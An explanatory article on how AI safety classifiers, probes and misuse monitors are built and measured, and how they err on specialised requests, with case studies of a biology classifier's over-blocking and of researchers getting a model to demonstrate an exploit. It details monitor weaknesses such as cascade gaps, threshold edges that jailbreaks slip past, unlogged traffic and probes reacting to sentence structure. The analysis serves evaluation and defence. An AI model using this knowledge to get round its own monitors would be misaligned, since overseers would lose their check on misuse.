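# How safety classifiers perform on specialised, detailed requests

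## What safety classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the main AI model, that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed. Companies that run large language models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use classifiers to keep people from getting help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm. The companies also train their main models to decline some requests, and they review conversations afterwards for signs of misuse.

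Developers mostly test these protections on short, general prompts. Professionals such as chemists and security engineers write in technical language, attach data and want a particular problem solved. A classifier that handles everyday chat well can do badly on such requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's best-known classifiers, contains an early example. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder graduate-level exam.

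### The path of one request

Suppose a hospital microbiologist pastes a table of antibiotic-resistance results into a chatbot and asks why two readings conflict. This is ordinary clinical work. A system with all the common protections can run four checks on the request.

An input classifier receives the request before the main model starts writing. Its input is the question, the table and usually the earlier turns of the conversation, so it can only estimate what an answer might contain.

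If the input classifier lets the request through, the main model may still decline in its own words. This model refusal comes from training and can depend on everything in the model's context, including the attachment and any instructions from the business whose application the microbiologist is using. OpenAI trains refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In OpenAI's biology tests of the model without classifiers, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 for safe responses to severe requests, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for not over-refusing benign requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

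The model's strictness also depends on the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a more conservative setting for accounts that the company rates as higher risk, in which the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. A test from one account without that rating therefore measures only one of the system's settings.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. In Anthropic's first system, this classifier received only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges each stretch of the answer together with the question. The added context matters in technical work, where a list of quantities may mean little until the reader knows what it is for. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair.

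OpenAI's live checks have two tiers. A fast classifier decides only whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower "safety reasoner" classifies the answer using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also watches for warning patterns inside the model. When it detects them, it pauses the answer, runs a separate check, and then blocks or resumes it. Specialists in these fields face the stricter checks more often than other users because of their subject, and the microbiologist's question would very likely reach the safety reasoner.

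Later, a misuse monitor may review the conversation along with others from the same account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can reveal behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safeguards. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that human review is needed because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent.

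Such a monitor covers more than any live check, but it can use only data that the provider keeps and can link. Users of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, must accept 30 days of data retention, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A business that uses OpenAI's programming interface can attach an identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI trace behaviour to a person and not just to the business. No check works on traffic that bypasses it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people could access. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging.

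Outsiders often cannot tell which check stopped a request. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, from the biology software company LatchBio, describes refusals in the company's own benchmark that all look like one block with little visible cause. Anthropic's interface gives more information. A provider block, a refusal from the provider's filter, carries a refusal marker and usually names a policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. It can arrive before any output or partway through an answer. A model refusal arrives as ordinary text, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

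Counting only refusals misses some classifier errors, because some interventions don't look like refusals. When a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model, which may well answer it, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes. If a developer has turned on automatic fallback, later turns in the conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those answers aren't marked as coming from a different model, so the developer has to check the model name and usage record returned with each response. Anthropic can also respond to a flag by adding instructions to the model's prompt, which changes the answer without refusing the request.

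### Three ways to build a classifier

Guard models, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, are language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples of allowed and disallowed text. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models focus on general conversation and lack deep knowledge of fields like finance, medicine and law. Anthropic similarly builds its classifiers by fine-tuning smaller Claude models on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution".

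A provider can instead give an unmodified language model fixed instructions followed by the user's text, and use the model's verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this with three Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. With this method, a provider can change its policy by changing only the prompt, but in that study eight alternative prompts did not significantly improve the models' judgements. The method is also expensive, and could double the cost of the service if a model as capable as the main one checks every exchange.

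A probe is a small classifier that works from the main model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest version takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word), averages over the text and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The system flags the text if $s$ exceeds a threshold. Because the main model has already computed the activations, a probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes matched Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But activations differ between models, so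 engineers have to train a new probe for each one.

Providers now combine these designs in a cascade. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a light classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a stronger one. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. A cascade misses any disallowed request that its first stage clears, however good the second stage is.

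### The measures

We assume for now that everyone agrees which requests are disallowed, although in specialised fields this is often untrue. Every request then falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are disallowed requests that the classifier blocks, and false negatives (FN) are disallowed requests that it lets through. False positives (FP) are allowed requests that it blocks, and true negatives (TN) are allowed requests that it lets through. Prevalence is the share of all requests that are disallowed.

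| Measure | Formula | Depends on prevalence? |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | No |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | No |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN), or 1 − recall | No |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Yes |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Yes |
| Youden's J | recall − false positive rate | No |
| AUC | area under the curve of recall against false positive rate | No |

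Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. A lower threshold catches more disallowed requests but also blocks more allowed ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology, Anthropic at first blocked almost every query to the model, knowing that this would stop many legitimate ones. Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so harmless requests blocked as part of the safety margin do not count as false positives, although they would if errors were counted by whether the request was harmless.

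AUC summarises a classifier's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen disallowed request scores higher than a randomly chosen allowed one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. But a provider runs the classifier at one threshold, usually with a very low false positive rate, and a good AUC may come from performance at thresholds that nobody would use.

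Youden's J describes a classifier at a single threshold and is zero if the classifier blocks everything or nothing. Its weakness is that it weights a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false positives equally. If 100 in a million requests are disallowed, one percentage point of recall is one request, while one percentage point of false positives is about 10,000 requests. Kramár and colleagues instead chose their thresholds using a weighted error that gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary, unrelated prompts.

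F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and papers on guard models often lead with it. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi R}{\pi(1+R) + (1-\pi)F}$$

A classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.90 on a test set where half the requests are disallowed, 0.64 where 10% are, and 0.15 where 1% are. Its J is 0.80 in all three cases. F1 scores from test sets with different prevalence are therefore not comparable, even for the same classifier. A high F1 can also be less impressive than it looks, since a system that blocks every request scores 0.67 on the test set where half the requests are disallowed.

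Violations are usually far rarer in real traffic than in a balanced test set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* estimates that 99.9534% of that model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy, so about one in 2,100 would.

### What an average can hide

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 20,000 are about biology. Across all subjects, 100 requests are disallowed, and 80 of those are about biology. The service's classifier performs well on every subject except biology.

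| | Biology | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Disallowed requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Disallowed and blocked | 48 | 18 | 66 |
| Allowed but blocked | 3,984 | 980 | 4,964 |
| Recall | 60% | 90% | 66% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

A provider could truthfully publish a false positive rate of about 0.5% while wrongly blocking one in five harmless biology requests. This would happen if biology made up 2% of the traffic and 80% of the wrongful blocks. Even if the false positive rate in biology then doubled to 40%, the overall rate would rise only to 0.9%.

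Most disallowed requests are in biology, so the overall recall of 66% mainly reflects how the classifier performs there, while the overall false positive rate of 0.5% mainly reflects how it performs on requests outside biology. Precision is low because disallowed requests are rare. When only one request in 10,000 is disallowed, a classifier with even a small false positive rate blocks far more allowed requests than disallowed ones.

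The flag rate in one field can be no higher than the overall rate divided by that field's share of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. (Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this a refusal rate on harmless queries; when violations are this rare, the two rates are nearly equal.) If biology were 2% of that traffic, the system could have flagged at most 2.5% of biology requests. For a speciality that made up 0.1% of traffic, the maximum would be 50%, so the overall rate would be almost no use to a buyer in that field.

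### Distribution shift and level of detail

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a classifier and the data it receives in use. If the invented classifier is moved from the general public to a biology institute, its false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 20% with no change to the software. Recall, false positive rate and J do not depend on prevalence, but they do depend on which allowed and disallowed requests are in the sample. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their early systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, but this does not guarantee the same refusal rate on a chemist's requests.

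Specialised requests differ from general ones in their level of detail, which is really four things:

- Technical vocabulary. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender or analyst assigns to an asset, to allow for risk. Choi and colleagues use the word to show how a general guard model can miss the point of a request.
- Concreteness of the task. A student asking how a laboratory method works and a researcher asking why it failed yesterday may use the same terms. Concreteness is also part of what makes an answer dangerous: the graders in Cunningham and colleagues' tests counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many criteria for detail as an unguarded model's answer.
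- Attached material, such as data files, code, images or retrieved documents.
- Length of context. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs generalised poorly to long ones.

These four features can vary separately. For example, a one-line request can be full of jargon, and a long contract can be in plain English with nothing attached. A tester who changes all four at once will learn whether errors went up or down, but not which change caused it.

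A buyer in a specialised field needs to know whether false positives or false negatives rise along each of these dimensions, and why. Either could rise. Harmless technical requests share words with dangerous ones, which could increase false positives, and a classifier that lacks knowledge of a field could miss real hazards in it. The causes may also differ. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, larger classifiers generally made fewer false positives on chemistry questions at the same robustness to attack, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked knowledge of the subject. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic chose a safety margin that blocks harmless requests, so a more knowledgeable classifier helps users only once the company narrows that margin.

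## Deciding what counts as an error

To count a classifier's errors, a tester needs a label for every request: should the system have blocked it or not? The formulas above take those labels as given. In specialised fields people often dispute them, and an apparent failure can have any of three causes:

- The policy never covered the category, so the classifier let the request through as designed.
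- The provider set the threshold wide on purpose and blocks requests that it knows are probably harmless.
- The classifier misjudged a request on which the policy is clear.

More training can correct misjudgements. It can't close a gap in the policy, because the classifier learns from examples that follow the policy.

### The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5

The near-total block on biology began with Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026. Blocked queries went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at first and Opus 5 by August.

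Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because of the model's ability. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company's assessments indicated that it could give a malicious user significant "uplift", meaning capabilities that the person could not find elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial work in biology can also look alike. For example, scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a classifier that could better separate such work from weapons research would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, so it refined the classifier after launch. This gave people in other fields immediate access to the model, but the broad classifier also blocked legitimate requests from biologists.

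In describing its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic explained that a wide threshold also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the boundary, so if the boundary is set well within the range of harmless requests, the answers the attacker gains are probably harmless.

Some users objected that the classifier blocked far more than biology. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* cites Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that Fable 5 refused inputs like "Hello". In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the input classifier switched his account to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session. Claude Code sends other material along with the user's message, so the classifier may have reacted to that material rather than the greeting.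 Either way, a disease modeller lost Fable 5 for programming as well as biology. Anthropic's argument about delay doesn't address this complaint, because the broad biology block was meant to keep the model available for everything else.

On August 7, Anthropic announced an updated classifier. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe the permitted uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. They then checked that it still generally triggered on harmful requests and on dual-use research. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85% across its products.

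Anthropic expected users to notice improvements in everyday questions about interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms, and learning biology in a course. It also expected clinicians to get more help. So the launch version had been over-blocking simple, general questions as well as highly detailed ones.

The 85% figure means that for every 100 biology fallbacks before the update, about 15 remained after it. It doesn't give the share of biology requests that still fall back, or the share of those that are harmless. If the launch version had stopped 90% of biology requests, for example, the new one would stop about 13.5%. Anthropic published no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the update let more of the dangerous requests through. The 85% also combines the effects of two changes. Anthropic moved the boundary so that more harmless requests counted as allowed,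 and it trained a classifier that was better at telling harmless from dual-use requests.

Fable 5 still falls back when it receives requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic says the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". It plans to serve people who do this work through programmes that verify who they are.

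Anthropic's help pages list biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, and Anthropic charges for biology requests that the classifier stops before any output. The false positive rate can be low even if nearly all of a drug developer's virology questions fall back, because Anthropic intends to block those questions and so doesn't count them as false positives. The company is less consistent about harmless requests inside the safety margin, which its definition of a false positive leaves out but its August announcement counts.

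### Telling the causes apart

Deciding what counts as an error starts with the provider's stated rules. A chemist who asked Fable 5 about toxin design in September was asking about something the policy restricts. A student's question about cell division that fell back in June was probably inside the safety margin. No published rule calls for blocking a greeting, so Famulare's case looks like a misjudgement, whatever triggered it.

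A tester has to check the rules for the particular classifier, because a company's general terms can be much broader. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits all weapons design and development. The biology classifier on most of its models has the narrower purpose of keeping novices from getting information that would help them develop known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. A request can therefore break the usage policy and still pass the classifier without this being an error.

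Where the rules are vague, the pattern of results gives some evidence of whether blocks are intended or mistaken. If a policy covers a whole topic, the system should block nearly every request on it, regardless of phrasing. If the policy includes a safety margin around a dangerous subject, blocks should become rarer as harmless requests move further from that subject. Misjudgements tend to be erratic, with different verdicts for harmless requests that have almost the same content. Outside observers cannot settle the question from these patterns alone, because a crude classifier that reacts to the word "virus" would produce much the same results as a deliberate ban on virology.

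The provider can judge blocked requests better because it has the classifier's scores. If a harmless request scored just above the threshold, a small change in the threshold would let it through. If it scored far above, either the rules cover it or the classifier made a large error, and a person who knows the rules can usually tell which.

Apparent misses also have to be checked before they count as errors. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government put export controls on the model after learning of their findings, and Anthropic suspended access for all users until July 1. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could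 produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that the classifier blocked only as a precaution.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others could repeat its comparison with named, publicly available models. If the conclusion is right, the Amazon result counts as a miss when the labels record what the provider meant to block, but not when they record what is dangerous. Anthropic still chose to block the technique, and its new classifier does so in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

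Each cause calls for a different response. If the policy has a gap, someone with authority over it must write a new rule before engineers can train a classifier to follow it. If the threshold is wide, the provider has to weigh the legitimate work it stops against the risk it avoids, and consider whether some users could have a different setting. Examples of individual mistakes are most useful for misjudgements, because engineers can add them to the training data or see from them that the classifier lacks context. If a provider blocks virology deliberately, a customer who reports 500 blocked virology prompts as bugs will not get the block lifted.

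### Requests with no correct label

So far the policy has been enough to decide each request, at least in principle. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains cases that a reader could not have decided even with the complete text.

The report describes five pieces of biological research by users in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. None of them used Fable 5.

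| Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Grant application for work to enhance the chikungunya virus | The classifier blocked all the exchanges |
| Planning of experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Classifiers confined the work to two of Anthropic's weaker models |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | No block; Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
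| Atlas of venom peptides, with a system for optimising them, aimed at painkillers and other drugs | Largely no block |
| Computational redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Largely no block |

Anthropic says the classifier largely let the last two projects through "by design", because they concerned new compounds rather than known weapons. These were gaps in coverage, so a better classifier trained on the same rules would have let them through too.

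Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

The people in the five cases are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they intended harm. It banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, a violation unrelated to their requests. News coverage was less careful. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the activity to "bad actors". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "potential plots", though it also reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate and erred towards caution. Anyone building a test set from the headlines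 would label all five cases as disallowed.

The orthopoxvirus application shows why the text was not enough. The applicants proposed to identify viral genes that shut down one of the host's antiviral defences, and to confirm that deleting such a gene weakens the virus in mice. Their stated aim was to understand immune evasion. A scientist who wants a weaker virus and someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the same function both need that knowledge, and they could submit identical applications.

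In the chikungunya case, Anthropic looked beyond the request. It investigated partly because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute. But an institution's name is weak evidence on its own, since many military laboratories do defensive research, and the bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context.

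Asking users about their purpose wouldn't settle whether a classifier had made an error either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the overall goal. They could have answered any question about their intentions honestly while contributing to a weapon.

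However well it is trained, a classifier that sees only the text of a request must treat identical requests alike. If 1,000 people send the same request and one of them would misuse the answer, the classifier must either block the 999 legitimate users too or allow all 1,000 requests. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about highly technical dual-use work, where "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and argues that providers also need information about accounts and institutions.

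### What to base the labels on

A tester still has to label each prompt, and one option is to label by content. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a set of protein-design prompts, assigns risk levels by fixed rules. A prompt is benign if it is about a human protein with no biosecurity flags. It is borderline if the protein comes from an organism that requires the second-highest level of laboratory containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. It is dual-use if the organism is on the US list of dangerous agents or requires the highest containment level, or if a standard protein database marks the protein as a toxin.

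Rules like these are easy to apply, and two testers who follow them will get the same labels. But the label depends on the protein, not on what the user wants to do with it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) treats a request to design peptides that bind a cobra toxin as legitimate research, because it resembles antivenom development. The *RefusalBench* rules would label the same request dual-use because it involves a snake toxin. Neither label is a mistake, and a classifier that blocked the request would look better on one test than on the other.

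Labels can also depend on the user group. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a biosecurity refusal test has "no single correct answer", and that an open consumer assistant should not face the same standard as a platform for verified scientists. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) includes a tier of prompts that models should refuse for the general public but answer for vetted researchers. A prompt in that tier has two correct labels, so a score means little unless the tester states which users it applies to. This approach suits buyers such as hospitals and biotechnology companies, which know who their users are. It works only if the provider can check who they are, and it does not help with a verified scientist who has bad intentions.

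The remaining option is to label by expected harm. Let $p$ be the probability that the person sending a request would misuse the answer, $H$ the additional harm that the answer would then cause, and $C$ the cost of blocking a legitimate user. Answering has an expected cost of $pH$, and blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. Blocking is the better choice when

$$pH > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

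If the harm is 10,000 times the loss from a wrongful block, the system should block a request once more than about one sender in 10,000 would misuse the answer. By this standard, the block is correct even though nearly everyone it stops will be innocent. Anthropic's fallback also fits the formula, because a user who gets an answer from Opus 5 loses only the difference between the two models, which lowers $C$ and justifies blocking more requests. $H$ includes only harm that the person couldn't have caused without the model, so it was close to zero for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report if weaker models could find them too.

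But nobody has good estimates of $p$ or $H$. The official US definition of dual-use research of concern, which *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* quotes, covers work that "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge for direct misuse with broad consequences. The same source points out that this is hard to forecast without insight into the minds and plans of malicious people. With a large enough guess for $H$, the formula would justify blocking all of biology. It can also mislead if $C$ covers only a user's lost time and omits, for example, a delayed vaccine.

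### How far labellers agree

If experts gave the same answers, a tester could rely on their judgement without settling the theory, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) note in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* that few empirical studies have examined how much reviewers agree about a project's risks, even though US policy recommends risk reviews for potential dual-use research of concern.

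A neighbouring task gives a hint. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two people each call half of the items harmful, they will agree on 50% by chance, so actual agreement on 60% gives a kappa of only 0.2.

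In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators graded models' replies. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.74 to 0.82 on whether a reply was an explicit refusal, 0.49 to 0.61 on whether it gave real assistance or cautious partial help, 0.16 to 0.50 on a five-point scale, and 0.08 to 0.25 on a structured scoring of intent. These results suggest that people can agree quite well on whether a system refused and still disagree about the purpose behind a request, which is the harder part of a dual-use label. The annotators were not labelling dual-use biology, however, so the numbers don't transfer directly.

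Benchmark builders often give buyers little information for judging the labels. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) reviews collections of malicious-code requests and finds that the checks on their labels range from a manual review by one author to no documented check. Labels from a language model can also be unreliable. The same paper cites work by Movva and colleagues in which GPT-4's safety ratings of conversations correlated with human ratings at 0.59, far too weakly to treat the two as interchangeable.

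Marshall and colleagues took more care, putting their prompts through three rounds of expert review and keeping only those the reviewers approved by consensus. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it probably also removes requests that experts would disagree about, which may be common in a professional's daily work. A classifier could therefore score well on the benchmark and still frustrate many of the specialists who use it.

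Disagreement also limits how low a measured error rate can go. If two qualified reviewers label the same test set and differ on 20% of the requests, a classifier that matches the first reviewer perfectly has a 20% error rate by the second's labels. A buyer who sees a claim of 95% accuracy on dual-use requests should therefore ask who labelled them and how often a second expert gave the same answer.

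## What published benchmark scores say about new data

Even if every label in a test set is undisputed, a classifier that gets 99% of the set right may score well below that for a buyer whose users write differently. Developers often build a benchmark by pooling several public collections of prompts and setting aside a random part of the pool for testing. The classifier hasn't seen the test prompts, but it has seen others from the same collections, which wouldn't be true of requests from a hospital.

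### Holding out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this matters for probes that detect malicious prompts. Its benchmark drew about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The malicious samples included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as an email. The harmless samples included general questions, writing tasks and emails from Enron.

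Fomin trained simple linear probes on the activations of four open models and tested them in two ways. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the samples into five parts, trains on four parts and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on every dataset except one and tests on the missing one, then repeats this for each dataset. (Fomin merged two closely related datasets, so there were 17 rounds.)

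| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, held-out datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

At an AUC of 0.996, the probe ranks a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one about 4 times in 1,000. At 0.912, it does so 88 times. The Llama probe scored 0.997 on the six datasets that have official test splits, so those scores did not indicate the higher error rate.

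The gap varied greatly between datasets. Llama's accuracy fell by 1.2 points on one of the six, from 97.9% to 96.7%, but by 25.4 points on another, from 94.5% to 69.1%. On the Enron emails it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of it, so small differences mean little. All of the Enron emails are harmless, so the false positive rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The Enron result is the study's closest match to the situation of a company whose everyday documents the developer never saw.

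The pooled AUC may slightly exaggerate the problem because it ranks predictions from 17 separately trained probes on a single scale, and a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. But accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't involve this mixing, also drops substantially.

### How a classifier can learn the source

A food company wants a classifier that finds recipes containing nuts, and it has two datasets. The first holds 1,000 recipes from a website that gives weights in grams, and all of them contain nuts. The second holds 1,000 nut-free recipes from an old cookbook that uses ounces.

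1. Training favours whatever separates the two groups most easily. The word "grams" does this perfectly, while nuts appear under dozens of names.
2. The company tests the classifier on recipes that it kept out of training. They come from the same website and cookbook, so "grams" still works and the AUC is 1.
3. A hospital kitchen starts using the classifier. Its recipes are all in grams and mostly nut-free. The classifier flags every one, and because they all get the same score, the AUC is 0.5.

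If the kitchen had used ounces, the same classifier would have missed every nut. A shortcut can therefore cause false positives or misses, depending on which training source the new text resembles.

Fomin's benchmark contains many shortcuts like this. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so recognising any of these 11 is enough to label its samples correctly. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using sparse features, which re-express the activations as a long list of candidate concepts, and 89.1% using the raw activations. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time.

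That shows a shortcut was available, but not that the probes used it. To look for signs of use, Fomin checked whether each sparse feature kept its weight when a dataset left the training data. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.5 when one dataset is removed has a retention of 0.25. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By that rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The share ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

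A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. Six of the 14 Llama features classed as shortcuts depended on Mosscap, the benchmark's main collection of attempts to extract a password. A feature that correctly detected such attempts would also lose its weight once nearly all the examples were gone. When Fomin removed all 14 features, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points. Other features may have carried the same information, but Fomin is right not to claim that these 14 caused the gap.

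*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by changing the text itself. The researchers took harmful requests that their probes detected almost perfectly and replaced the dangerous content with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length. A request to make a weapon might become a request to make bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When the harmless requests were reworded to break up the sentence pattern, the probes correctly allowed 83% to 100% of them. So the probes were reacting largely to sentence structure. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar datasets, which also suggests that scoring well on the benchmarks didn't require much understanding.

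Wang and colleagues' probes could use easier shortcuts than Fomin's because each was trained on just one malicious and one harmless dataset. They were also much less accurate on unseen harmful datasets. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, their Llama-3.1-8B probes detected 29.0% or 7.5% of requests, depending on the training data, while Fomin's probe for the same model detected 42.8%. The probe designs differ in other ways, but these results are consistent with the idea that training on more sources helps.

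Fomin tried seven standard ways to improve a classifier's accuracy on datasets it wasn't trained on, including training it to hide which dataset a sample came from, giving small datasets more weight, and deleting the shortcut features. None raised average accuracy on held-out datasets by more than 0.7 percentage points, and the worst, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, lowered it by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so some of the information that identifies a dataset probably also helps to identify an attack.

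David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, had more success by adding a short instruction that asks the model to classify the user's message, then applying the probe to the activations at the end of that instruction. Averaged across held-out datasets, this raised AUC by up to about 4 points, depending on the model. Asking for the meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". One of the three models was already close to its ceiling and gained little, and David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap.

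### What carries over to a product

Fomin's probes were built for research, and nobody deploys them as they are. A provider may have far more training data, including real traffic, and may test on unfamiliar sources before release. Fomin ran some available guard models on the benchmark but couldn't retrain them with one dataset left out, so the gap for those products hasn't been measured. Fomin and David both work for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and benefits if buyers doubt existing protections. However, the datasets and Fomin's code are public, so others can check the result.

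A bigger problem in interpreting these scores is that a new dataset can bring a new policy as well as new text. When Fomin held out Mosscap, the probe lost most of its training examples of password extraction, and its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. Some of that drop came from testing the probe on a rule its training had barely covered, so in the terms used earlier it is partly a policy gap and only partly a misjudgement.

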